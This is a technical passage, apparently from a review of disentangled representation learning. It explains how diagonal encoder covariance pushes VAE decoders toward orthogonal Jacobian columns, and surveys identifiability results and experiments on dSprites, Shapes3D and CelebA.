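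Rolínek and colleagues give an example with a linear decoder, whose Jacobian is the same everywhere. It turns two latents, x and y, into three outputs:

4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y.

The columns are (4, −3, 5) for x and (1, 1, −1) for y. If the encoder adds independent noise with variances σx² and σy², the expected squared error from the noise is

(16 + 9 + 25)σx² + (1 + 1 + 1)σy² = 50σx² + 3σy².

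The coefficients are the squared lengths of the columns. Less noise would reduce this error but raise the KL term. For active latents with small σ, the part of the KL term that depends on the noise is approximately −½ ln(σx²σy²). Rotating the means doesn't change their distance from zero, so the rest of the KL term stays the same. We can therefore compare rotations at equal KL by fixing σx²σy². We set it to 1, because any other value would multiply all the errors below by the same factor.

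The two parts of the error, 50σx² and 3σy², then have a product of 150. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the minimum error is 2√150 ≈ 24.5, at σx² ≈ 0.24 and σy² ≈ 4.1. The encoder represents x more precisely because x has more influence on the output.

After a 45° rotation, the new columns are the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2. Their squared lengths are 22.5 and 30.5, so the minimum error is 2√(22.5 × 30.5) = 52.4, more than twice the error before the rotation at the same KL divergence. Both latents now strongly affect the output, so the encoder can no longer encode one of them imprecisely without adding a lot of error.

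The original axes are not quite the best. The minimum error is always twice the product of the column lengths. The two columns also form the sides of a parallelogram, and rotating the latents doesn't change its area. The product of the side lengths is at least as large as the area, and the two are equal only when the sides meet at a right angle. Here the area is √(50 × 3 − 4²) = √134, where −4 is the inner product of the columns, so no rotation can bring the error below 2√134 = 23.2. A rotation of about 5° from the original axes achieves this:

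| Latent axes | Squared column lengths | Minimum error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 and 3 | 24.5 |
| Rotated by 45° | 30.5 and 22.5 | 52.4 |
| Columns at right angles | 50.3 and 2.7 | 23.2 |

PCA would choose the same axes. If each latent has a variance of 1 over the dataset, the squared length of its column is the variance it contributes to the output. When the columns are at right angles, one latent contributes 50.3 of the total variance of 53, which is the most any single direction can contribute.

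### From linear decoders to neural networks

A neural network's Jacobian differs from image to image, but if the noise is small, the decoder is approximately linear in the region that the noise covers, and the same argument applies around each image's mean. Rolínek and colleagues studied this case by minimising the logarithm of the noise error, summed over images, while holding the reconstructions from the means and the total KL term constant. They proved that every local minimum is global and that, at every minimum, the Jacobian has orthogonal columns for every image.

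The actual VAE objective does not include the logarithm, but the same result holds without it for each image separately. The proof also uses a simplified KL term, which assumes that each latent is either clearly active or clearly inactive. On five datasets, the simplified term came within 3% of the real one during the first tenth of training and stayed within that range until the end.

PCA produces orthogonal columns and also selects the directions in which the data vary most. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) proved in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that the noise in a linear VAE makes the latents line up with those directions too. They have no equivalent theorem for nonlinear networks, but argue that such a network does something similar within each small region of the data.

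### Removing the diagonal covariance

If the diagonal covariance is responsible for the alignment, an encoder that can output any covariance should lose it. Rolínek and colleagues trained such a model on dSprites with β = 4 and compared it with three others. They scored disentanglement with a variant of MIG that measures how well each latent predicts a factor, instead of their mutual information. They also measured how far the Jacobian's columns were from orthogonal, with 0 meaning exactly orthogonal:

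| Model | Disentanglement | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

With a full covariance, the β-VAE was barely more disentangled than an autoencoder with no noise or KL term. It still had the Gaussian prior and the same weight on the KL term, so neither is enough to align the latents. This is a problem for any explanation of the β-VAE that relies only on limited information or independent latents. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, a more flexible encoder also lowered disentanglement.

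The β-VAE's score varied considerably between random starts (standard deviation 0.15). Runs with more nearly orthogonal columns tended to score higher, as the theory predicts. But the columns can remain far from orthogonal. On MNIST, their distance from orthogonality was 1.59 for an ordinary VAE, 1.83 for an autoencoder and 2.11 for a random decoder.

### Factors of equal importance

Orthogonality doesn't determine the axes when two latents have equally strong effects. If two columns are at right angles and have the same length, rotating the two latents gives another such pair, so the noise causes the same error at every rotation.

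Rolínek and colleagues demonstrated this with points from a square, mapped linearly into three dimensions. When the two factors had the same scale, four training runs produced four differently rotated codes, and the average disentanglement score was 0.51. The score rose to 0.76 when one factor's scale was 1.2 times the other's, and to 0.98 at 1.5 times. PCA also can't identify the factors' axes when the scales are equal, because the variance of a uniform square is the same in every direction.

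The VAE in this experiment thus found the factors because they differed in variance. Statistical independence was not enough, since the factors were independent in all three cases, including the one in which the latent axes were randomly oriented.

Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites may be close to such a tie, since moving a shape one pixel sideways changes about as many pixels as moving it one pixel up. β-VAEs often separate the two anyway, so local orthogonality is probably only part of the explanation.

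### The limit of small decoder noise

Rolínek and colleagues studied the error from noise separately from the rest of the objective. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, extended the analysis to encoders with other covariance structures and derived the constraint that each one places on the decoder's Jacobian. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, then asked what happens to the whole ELBO as the variance of the decoder's noise, s², approaches zero. They assumed an invertible decoder with as many outputs as latents. Their argument has three steps:

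1. When the decoder adds almost no noise, only codes very close to a single point could have produced a given image. The encoder's best mean approaches that point, so the encoder approximately inverts the decoder.
2. Around that point, the decoder is approximately linear with Jacobian J, and the true posterior is approximately a Gaussian with covariance s²(JᵀJ)⁻¹. The entries of JᵀJ are the inner products of the columns, so this covariance is diagonal only if the columns are orthogonal.
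3. A diagonal encoder can therefore match the true posterior only if the columns are orthogonal. Otherwise some divergence remains, and this divergence is the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood.

The result is

ELBO ≈ log p(x) − (Σₖ ln ‖Jₖ‖ − ln |det J|),

where ‖Jₖ‖ is the length of column k and |det J| is the volume that the columns span. The penalty in brackets compares the product of the lengths with the volume, just as the parallelogram argument did. It is zero when the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. If we use the area of the parallelogram as the volume in the earlier example, the penalty is 0.06 nats for the original axes, 0.82 after the 45° rotation and 0 for the best axes.

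On this account, the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood is useful, although VAE users usually regard it as a drawback of an approximate encoder. Training can close the gap by making the decoder's columns orthogonal. Training on the exact log-likelihood would not favor orthogonal columns.

To test the formula, the team trained only the encoder and fixed the decoder to a known function with non-orthogonal columns, which let them compute the exact log-likelihood. As the decoder's noise decreased, the ELBO approached the penalised log-likelihood rather than the plain one.

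Reizinger and colleagues also trained an ordinary VAE on drawn shapes with four factors. In the best run, each factor's correlation with its latent was 0.93 for size and about 0.99 for colour and the two positions. This was an easier test than dSprites because they left out shape and rotation, which are known to cause trouble, and chose a prior from the same family as the factors' true distribution. They suspect that the VAE succeeded because the factors in their data had nearly orthogonal effects, which was presumably not true of the datasets in the study of 12,000 models.

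The theory also fits the β-VAE less well than the ordinary VAE. β in effect multiplies the decoder's noise variance, so a high β moves the model away from the small-noise limit. The team acknowledge that it is unclear whether their assumptions match common practice.

*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) argues that the proof of the formula is invalid. According to the paper, the proof uses the inequality |a² − b²| ≤ (a − b)², which fails for a = 2 and b = 1, where the left side is 3 and the right side is 1. It also says the proof drops a term containing the decoder's higher derivatives without justification. The formula could still hold even if the proof is faulty, and the fixed-decoder experiment supports it, but it may need further assumptions.

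### An exact identity and its limits

Allen starts instead from an identity that holds exactly at any level of decoder noise. If the encoder can output any Gaussian, its best covariance Σ for an image satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + E_q[JᵀJ − R] / (βs²).

Here R contains the decoder's second derivatives, weighted by each pixel's reconstruction error, and is zero for a linear decoder. A diagonal encoder can reach this optimum only if the off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ − R average to zero. Training the decoder to raise the ELBO therefore pushes them towards zero.

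Allen calls a decoder disentangled if the distribution of its noise-free outputs splits into independent one-dimensional parts, each controlled by one latent. This is equivalent to two conditions on the Jacobian:

- its columns are orthogonal;
- the length of each column depends only on that column's own latent.

The identity encourages both conditions but doesn't guarantee either. It constrains an average over the encoder's distribution, so positive and negative entries can cancel each other, and so can JᵀJ and R. It also applies only where the encoder places its codes. Even if JᵀJ and R are both diagonal near an image's code, the condition on column lengths follows only approximately. Allen suggests these gaps may explain why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently.

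The condition on column lengths is also stricter than most people would require of separate concepts. Moving a large heart by one pixel changes more pixels than moving a small one, so the length of the column for position depends on size. A code with one latent for size and one for each position coordinate, which is what researchers hope to find in dSprites, would therefore fail Allen's definition.

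The identity suggests another reason why raising β helps. A higher β makes the encoder's distributions wider, so each one constrains the decoder over a larger region, and the regions for different images overlap more. To test this, Allen trained models with ten latents on dSprites. Both MIG and the diagonality of JᵀJ broadly increased with β when the covariances were diagonal, but neither showed a clear trend when the covariances were full.

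Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both good disentanglement and sharp reconstructions. A constant β of 0.001 also gave sharp reconstructions, but disentanglement was poor. Lowering β gradually resembles the method of Burgess and colleagues, who gradually raised the capacity of the latent code during training.

Allen repeated the comparison between diagonal and full covariances on CelebA. With β = 4 and diagonal covariances, separate latents controlled background shade, face orientation, lighting and background colour. With full covariances, the traversals were less clear, although the reconstructions were about equally good. The latents divided sharply into active and inactive only in the diagonal models, so that division also seems to depend on the diagonal covariance. The only evidence that these latents match concepts is from traversals.

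### Altering the images but not the factors

If a VAE's axes depend on how the latents affect pixels, it should be possible to stop them lining up with the factors by changing the pixels slightly. Zietlow and colleagues tested this on dSprites and Shapes3D by adding a faint pattern to every image. Each altered image still corresponded to one combination of factor values, and the factors were still independent.

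They used the variation between training runs to design the patterns:

1. Train β-VAEs from several random starts, and keep the models with the highest and the lowest MIG.
2. Freeze both encoders and continue to give them the original images, so that their codes stay the same.
3. Train a new network that receives an image's factor values and produces a pattern to add to the image. Reward it for making the altered image easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. Meanwhile, train the two decoders to reconstruct the altered images.
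4. Add the patterns to the whole dataset, and train new models on the result.

The patterns could change a pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the team made versions of both datasets with random noise of the same maximum size.

On Shapes3D, the entangled models that guided the design repeatedly mixed wall colour and viewing direction across two latents in the same way. When the two latents are plotted as the coordinates of a point, wall colour sets the point's angle and viewing direction sets its distance from the centre. The ordinary images therefore already allowed this competing solution, and the patterns made the models more likely to learn it.

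The team then trained each method from ten random starts. Besides the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, they included two methods that learn from sequences of images: SlowVAE, a VAE that expects most factors to change little from one image to the next, and permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which trains a classifier and has no encoder noise or KL term. The table gives the average MIG:

| Method | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise |
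|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, the patterns cut the β-VAE's MIG from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 of a plain autoencoder, whereas random noise did not lower the score. The scores of the other VAEs also fell sharply. PCL stayed near 0.45, so the altered images still contained enough information to recover the factors about as well as before. PCL has an advantage over the β-VAE because it uses the order of the images, but SlowVAE also uses the order, and its score fell to 0.13.

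The dSprites results are less clear, because noise alone lowered the β-VAE's MIG from 0.23 to 0.14, more than half as much as the patterns did. For FactorVAE, noise was more harmful than the patterns. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images differ relatively little, so noise can hide the less important factors, such as rotation.

With other scores, the effect of the patterns is harder to distinguish from the effect of noise, even on Shapes3D. The β-VAE's DCI was 0.73 on the original images, 0.43 on the altered ones and 0.56 with noise. PCL's DCI stayed between 0.67 and 0.71.

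To check whether the scores were low because the altered images needed different settings, the team varied the main setting of each method, such as β, on Shapes3D. Most of the decline remained. Much stronger regularisation raised some of the scores again, but only once models had fewer active latents than there were factors, and the team discarded those runs.

The network that produced the patterns first compressed all the factor values into a single number, so the patterns added to the images a new visible quantity that can depend on several factors at once. A latent that tracks this quantity describes the altered images accurately, even though it lowers the score. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what determines a VAE's axes than about whether the VAE represents images incorrectly.

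### What to expect from natural data

Zietlow and colleagues designed the patterns using the recorded factors and trained models, so the experiment doesn't show that photographs contain anything similar. They leave open whether the structure that helps VAEs on drawn and rendered images also exists in real data. Their results show that a high score on Shapes3D depends on a fortunate match between its pixels and the VAE's inductive biases. A β-VAE that succeeds there may fail on other images with equally simple, independent factors.

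In photographs, a VAE is likely to miss concepts that change few pixels. According to the theory, it is more likely to isolate the others if they change the pixels by different amounts and in ways that don't overlap much. Head angle, lighting and background colour fit this description. Smiling and opening the mouth both change the pixels around the lips, so their columns are probably not orthogonal, which would make a VAE more likely to mix them. This may partly explain the very low SAP scores on CelebA's labelled attributes.

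Orthogonality also depends on how the data are measured. Doubling the weight of the red channel in every photograph adds no information and leaves every concept as recognisable as before, but it changes the inner products between columns and so may change the axes a VAE learns.

Some data may not allow orthogonal columns at all. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (Sorrenson, Olischläger and colleagues, 2025) treats the images that a decoder can produce as a curved surface, with the latents as coordinates on it. A smooth two-dimensional surface always has orthogonal coordinates, at least within small regions. A surface with three or more dimensions can twist so that no orthogonal coordinates exist even locally, and a VAE with a diagonal covariance can't represent it well. The paper introduces a VAE with a full covariance that takes only slightly more compute to train and substantially improves the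 likelihood of image data. However, the dSprites and CelebA comparisons suggest that a full covariance would remove the main reason for the axes to be interpretable.

Latent axes are harder to interpret when data fall into separate groups. In *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, Kalinin (2026) analysed a simplified VAE in which each class of data has a single typical example, with scientific uses such as microscopy in mind. The encoder's covariance can make the regions that different classes occupy line up with the latent axes. But that alignment alone doesn't mean that each axis represents a separate physical factor, so scientists still have to check the latents against measurements.

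## Recovering factors from orthogonal effects

A diagonal covariance makes some latent axes more likely than others, but it doesn't guarantee that the axes match the factors. Guaranteeing a match requires a proof that the data determine the factors. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out such a proof if the method uses more than unlabelled inputs and the assumption that the factors are independent. Researchers have added either extra information about each input or restrictions on the model.

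### Identifiable VAEs

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, used extra information. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) needs a second observed variable u with every input, such as the time of a recording or a class label. The prior then depends on u:

p(z|u) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ|u).

The latents are independent at each value of u, but their distributions must change with u in enough different ways. If u can change k parameters of each latent's distribution, n latents require nk + 1 values of u, and the parameter changes from one of these values to each of the other nk must be linearly independent. Five Gaussian latents whose means and variances both change therefore need at least 11 values. The decoder, without noise, must also give different outputs for different latent values. If these conditions and some smoothness conditions hold, the data determine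 the latents up to their order and a separate transformation of each one.

Suppose that two independent Gaussian latents have variances of 1 and 4 in the morning, and 4 and 1 in the afternoon. Rotating them by 45° produces latents with a correlation of −0.6 in the morning and +0.6 in the afternoon. These correlations cancel when the recordings are pooled, but they show the mixing when the morning and afternoon are analyzed separately. If only the means changed and both variances stayed at 1, the rotated latents would be independent at both times of day. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the rotation can't be identified in that case.

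They tested the method on simulated time series with five sources, divided into 40 segments of 1,000 points, and used the segment number as u. They scored each model with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each latent with a different source and averages the correlations. The iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the sources.

The method is no longer fully unsupervised, because someone has to supply u. A time stamp takes almost no effort to obtain, but a class label requires human annotation, and a folder of unordered photographs may have neither. The guarantee also doesn't cover a factor whose distribution is the same at every value of u. The published paper extended the result to discrete data, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a decoder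 that outputs the probability of a white pixel, which many models of dSprites use.

### Why orthogonality alone leaves a choice

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) use no extra variable in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They define concepts as factors whose effects on the data, given by the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, are orthogonal at every point. VAE training only encourages this property, whereas Simon and colleagues assume it holds exactly for the process that produced the data. Their concepts may be correlated. Hair length and gender, for example, are different concepts even though they often go together.

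Their example of a ball on a field shows why orthogonality isn't enough. The two numbers that describe the ball's position could be its distances along the length and width of the field (Cartesian coordinates) or its distance and direction from the centre (polar coordinates). Moving the ball outwards is always at right angles to moving it around the centre, just as moving it along the field is at right angles to moving it across, so both descriptions have orthogonal effects.

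The two descriptions differ in which combinations of values can occur. On a rectangular field, every position along the length can occur with every position across the width, but the possible distances from the centre depend on the direction. If the field measures 100 by 60 metres, the ball can be 55 metres from the centre only in directions close to the corners. Therefore, only in the Cartesian description can each factor vary over its whole range whatever the value of the other.

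This criterion depends on the shape of the field. If the field were a slice of a ring, every distance from the ring's centre could occur with every direction, so the criterion would select the polar description. But a person's concepts of "left" and "far" wouldn't change with the field.

### The two propositions

Simon and colleagues prove two results about the decoder that generated the data. Both assume that:

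- the decoder is invertible and real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point;
- its columns are orthogonal everywhere;
- varying several factors together adds nothing that varying them one at a time would not reveal;
- the region of possible factor values is simply connected, so it has no holes running through it;
- the decoder stays well behaved at the extremes of each factor's range, where no factor may lose its effect on the data.

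The first proposition also assumes that the factors are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. The second allows the factors to depend on one another, but requires them to have bounded ranges within which every combination of values can occur. In both cases, if two models satisfy the conditions and fit the data distribution exactly, their latents are the same except that they may be reordered and each may be stretched or reversed.

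The proof of the second proposition also explains the condition on varying factors together:

1. Take two decoders that satisfy the conditions and produce the same data. Every data point then has a code under each decoder, which gives a map from one set of codes to the other.
2. Because both decoders have orthogonal columns, the Jacobian of this map is a diagonal matrix, times a rotation or reflection R, times another diagonal matrix. The diagonal matrices only stretch individual latents, so only R can mix them.
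3. Since every combination occurs, stretching each latent separately turns both sets of codes into cubes. The map must take faces to faces and edges to edges.
4. Only one latent varies along an edge. There, R can do no more than reorder the latents or reverse their directions, and it stays constant along the edge.
5. At a corner, R therefore doesn't change when any latent varies alone. By the condition on joint variation, it doesn't change when several vary together either. A real-analytic function whose derivatives all vanish at one point is constant, so R never mixes the latents.

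Without the condition on joint variation, the argument would stop at step 4. For a square with coordinates x and y, R could still rotate by an angle proportional to x(1 − x)y(1 − y). This angle is zero on all four edges but not inside the square.

Simon and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that an effect that appears only when several factors vary together would belong to none of them. The condition is harder to assess than orthogonality because it concerns the relation between two decoders. Researchers can measure the angles between a single trained model's columns, but they can't check this condition from that model alone.

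### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

The results in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* are consistent with the impossibility theorem, although the paper presents them as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The theorem lets the decoder be any function, so the decoder can always compensate for a mixing of the factors. Simon and colleagues exclude most of those decoders. According to a 2025 overview, *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, researchers generally obtain identifiability by restricting the decoder, the prior or both.

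The orthogonality condition rules out the replacement factors in the earlier example of a square that varies in position and size. The theorem replaced position and size with two new factors that were also independent and uniform, but that each mixed the original two. Suppose that position and size have orthogonal effects of equal strength. The effects of the new factors are also at right angles at the centre of both ranges, but they meet at about 133° when position is 0.9 and size is 0.5, so the decoder for the new factors breaks the condition.

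If position and size were Gaussian instead, and their effects were still equally strong, rotating them by 45° would give two new factors that were also independent and whose effects were also at right angles everywhere. The original factors could not then be distinguished from the rotated ones using the data, which is why the first proposition allows at most one Gaussian factor.

The first proposition can apply to VAEs even though the standard prior makes every latent Gaussian, because the factors can have other distributions. A decoder can stretch a Gaussian latent into a uniformly distributed position, which changes the length of a column but not its direction. A VAE can therefore represent uniform factors with Gaussian latents and orthogonal columns. Rotating those latents would generally make the columns non-orthogonal, as in the example with the square.

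The difficulty remains when the data come from several Gaussian factors with equally strong effects. When the strengths differ, the requirement that at most one factor be Gaussian can be stricter than necessary. Allen shows that a linear VAE with a diagonal covariance has a unique best decoder, up to the order and sign of its latents, even though all the latents are Gaussian.

A proof that the data determine the factors also doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Independent uniform factors are not Gaussian, so the first proposition doesn't rule out recovering them, but the VAEs of Rolínek and colleagues failed to find them in the square with equal scales.

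### 720 normalizing flows

To test the propositions, Simon and colleagues trained normalizing flows, whose likelihood can be calculated exactly. Flows have no encoder noise, so their ordinary training does not favour orthogonal columns. The team compared ordinary flows with flows trained with a penalty on non-orthogonal columns, the same penalty that appears in the formula for the ELBO with small decoder noise.

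The data came from 3, 6 or 9 factors, which were either independent or strongly dependent. In the dependent case, the team drew a quarter of the points uniformly, so every combination of values could occur. They transformed the factors with one of two kinds of orthogonal function. The simpler kind preserves all angles, and the more general kind can stretch directions by different amounts. The team trained 30 models for each combination of settings, with and without the penalty, for a total of 720.

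All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but the ordinary ones consistently failed to recover the factors. Those with the penalty did much better and often came close to perfect recovery. Dependent factors were about as easy to recover as independent ones. The paper also compares flows with VAEs on six independent factors:

| Model | MCC | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow without penalty | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
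| Ordinary VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Flow with penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

MCC is a lenient score, since even the unsuccessful flows reach 0.71. MIG and DCI separate the models far more clearly. The VAEs fall in between, as expected if their noise encourages orthogonality without enforcing it. Simon and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to the VAE's penalty on information.

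These results are good evidence that the penalty works when the assumptions hold, since the team built the data to satisfy them. They are much weaker evidence that it works on photographs. A flow has as many outputs as latents, so each data point had at most nine numbers. The penalty requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images, and recovery was already worse with nine factors than with fewer.

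The training also used some knowledge of the answer. Flows sometimes got stuck in solutions where the set of codes folded over itself, so the team added a penalty that kept points near the edge of the data inside the expected region of latent space. They acknowledge that this requires mild prior knowledge, and report that training can succeed without the penalty but fails more often. For dependent factors, they built the assumption that every combination can occur into the flow's prior.

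In another experiment, the team gave the flows the shape of the region the factors were drawn from. As their theory for angle-preserving functions predicts, the flows recovered the factors up to the symmetries of that shape. A crescent allowed two solutions, because a nonlinear transformation maps the crescent onto itself.

### Replacing the diagonal posterior with a flow

The flow experiments added orthogonality to models that lacked it. Simon and colleagues also tried to remove it from a β-VAE by replacing the diagonal Gaussian approximate posterior with a normalizing flow, which can represent correlated and non-Gaussian distributions. They kept the rest of the architecture, the training procedure and the objective. The averages over ten random seeds were:

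| Dataset and score | β-VAE, diagonal posterior | β-VAE, flow posterior |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, MIG | 0.107 | 0.044 |
| dSprites, DCI | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| dSprites, FactorVAE score | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Shapes3D, MIG | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Shapes3D, DCI | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3D, FactorVAE score | 0.84 | 0.71 |

All five scores in the paper fell on both datasets. The drop in the FactorVAE score on dSprites is small compared with the spread between seeds, which was about 0.10 for both models. The β-VAE was also a weak baseline on dSprites. Its MIG of 0.107 is less than half the 0.23 that Zietlow and colleagues obtained on the same dataset.

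According to Simon and colleagues, if only independence mattered, a more flexible posterior would help disentanglement because it can match the independent prior more closely. The flow's lower scores count against the idea that only independence matters, but they don't show that the loss of orthogonality was the only cause. The flow can also change how much information the latents carry, which of them become inactive and how easily training finds a good solution. The comparison includes disentanglement scores but no measure of how orthogonal the two decoders were. The scores also require one value per latent for each image, and a flow has no single value as natural for this purpose as a Gaussian's mean, μ.

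The earlier experiments with a full covariance give clearer evidence, because the posterior stayed Gaussian and Rolínek and colleagues also measured orthogonality. Those experiments and the flow result together make it likely that orthogonality is a large part of the explanation. A more direct test would be to keep the flow posterior, penalise non-orthogonal decoder columns, and check whether the scores recover.

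### Do human concepts have orthogonal effects?

Simon and colleagues make orthogonality part of the definition of a concept rather than a property to verify in each dataset. This makes the mathematics clear, but whether people's concepts fit the definition is an empirical question, and in simple images only some do.

When a white bar with slightly blurred ends moves right on a black background, the pixels at its left end darken and those at its right end brighten. Widening the bar about its centre brightens the pixels at both ends. In the inner product of these two changes, the contributions from the two ends cancel, so position and width have orthogonal effects on the image.

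The positions of the two ends also have orthogonal effects, because each one changes different pixels. A person could reasonably describe the bar either way. The second proposition favours centre and width if every centre occurs with every width, and the two ends if every left end occurs with every right end. A person might instead describe the bar by its left end and width, but those factors can't be recovered this way because their effects meet at 45°.

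Lighting and skin colour are harder to recover because their effects on an image aren't orthogonal. Suppose that brighter light brightens every pixel in a portrait by the same amount, while lighter skin evenly brightens only the face, which fills 40% of the picture. The cosine of the angle between these effects is √0.4, or 0.63, so the angle is about 51°. An orthogonal description would use the brightness of the face and of the background. These are easy to name, but they aren't what people usually mean by lighting and skin colour.

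The requirement that every combination of factors can occur is more intuitive. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. If one property completely determined another, no method could separate them from the data alone. However, the paper's propositions concern continuous factors, and many concepts, such as wearing glasses or being a heart instead of a square, are either present or absent.

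### Correlated factors

Rare combinations of factors are a practical problem even when they are possible. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* proves that, under certain conditions, when the true factors are correlated, a model with an independent prior can match the data distribution perfectly only if its latents are entangled. If foot length and height each had their own latent, such a model would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in the data, which would lower its likelihood.

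This doesn't conflict with the second proposition of Simon and colleagues, because their flows learned a prior that could contain dependence. An ordinary VAE has a fixed, independent prior, so orthogonality and the prior favor different latents when factors are correlated.

Träuble and colleagues measured the effect in a study of 4,260 models, of which 2,880 were unsupervised. They sampled two factors, c₁ and c₂, with probability proportional to

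exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/(2σ²)),

where α puts the factors on the same scale and a smaller σ makes the correlation stronger. They then scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the latents, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. On Shapes3D, with object size and viewing angle correlated, the averages were:

| σ | Size and viewing angle | Typical uncorrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
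| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No correlation | 0.08 | 0.08 |

VAEs thus coped with weak but not strong correlation. At σ = 0.2, one latent typically followed the main trend, in which size and viewing angle increase together, and another followed deviations from it. PCA would produce similar axes. The effect was smaller on the other two datasets, where the score for the correlated pair rose from 0.11 to 0.17 (dSprites) and from 0.16 to 0.20 (MPI3D).

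At σ = 0.2, the formula makes the rarest combinations about 270,000 times less likely than those on the main trend. They are still possible, as the second proposition requires, but a finite dataset will contain almost none of them. One entangled model could still reconstruct images with combinations it had never seen, so it had learned more about the two factors than was apparent from its axes.

A small amount of supervision removed much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression from the two entangled latents to the two factors, then replaced the latents with its predictions. The entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. More labels barely helped. They also trained models on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, without labelling which one. This often gave a perfect DCI score, even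 when the factors were strongly correlated. Both methods use information that a set of single, unlabelled images doesn't contain.

### Other conditions for identifiability

Orthogonality is one of several recent proposals for restricting the model. Another is to change the prior. *Bayes-Factor-VAE* had already argued that a standard Gaussian suits nuisance factors, but that long-tailed distributions are better for the factors that account for most of the variation. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, use a mixture of Gaussians, which lets the latents form clusters. This resembles an iVAE with u unobserved, since the cluster plays the role of the class label.

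The decoder must be piecewise affine, as networks with the common ReLU activation are, for the data to determine the distribution of the latents up to an affine transformation. This transformation can still rotate and mix the latents. Stronger assumptions about the prior and the decoder reduce the ambiguity to the order, scale and offset of each latent. A single Gaussian prior is a mixture with one component, so the weaker guarantee covers some ordinary VAEs, but it doesn't determine which axes are correct.

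Patil and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Learning Disentangled Representations*, extend the idea with a hierarchical mixture prior whose number of components can grow with the data. Their identifiability guarantee comes from the structure of this prior. They report that the method consistently beats strong baselines on Shapes3D and MPI3D without careful tuning or an added penalty such as total correlation. The mixture is an attractive alternative for concepts that form clusters, such as object shapes, because these fit poorly with a theory of smooth, continuous factors. However, the designers of both datasets chose the factors and combined them systematically.

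*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by their effects on the observed variables, as Simon and colleagues do, but covers several possible restrictions on those effects. One is sparsity, where each factor affects only some of the variables. The guarantees still hold when the distribution of the factors changes, even if the factors become correlated, and they don't require an invertible decoder. However, they identify groups of latents, so in a group that represents an object's pose, for example, no single latent has to represent its angle.

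*Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) combines sparse effects with changes in the latents' distribution between domains, such as sets of images from different sources. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) compares classes of observations. If sharks and turtles share the concept "ocean" but only turtles have a shell, comparing the two classes can separate the shell from the concepts that belong to sharks. The theory doesn't assume orthogonal effects, and it can guarantee that some concepts are identifiable even when the data are too uniform to identify the rest. The method needs a class label for every image, much as an iVAE does.

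*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) needs no such labels. During training, it exchanges random subsets of latents between two images and rewards the model when the combined code produces a valid image. The rule for which latents to exchange depends on the kind of factor the user wants to separate, so the method still uses some knowledge of the desired factors, even though nobody labels an image. It trains the model to make factors recombinable, whereas the second proposition of Simon and colleagues assumes that the factors in the data can be recombined.

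## Whether people can use the latents

A code can score well on MIG or DCI and still confuse the people meant to read it. Both scores compare latents with factors chosen by a dataset's makers. They measure human understanding only if people think in terms of those factors and can tell what each latent does. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested this by having people use the latents. They knew of no earlier work that had compared disentanglement scores with human understanding.

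### Matching a target with sliders

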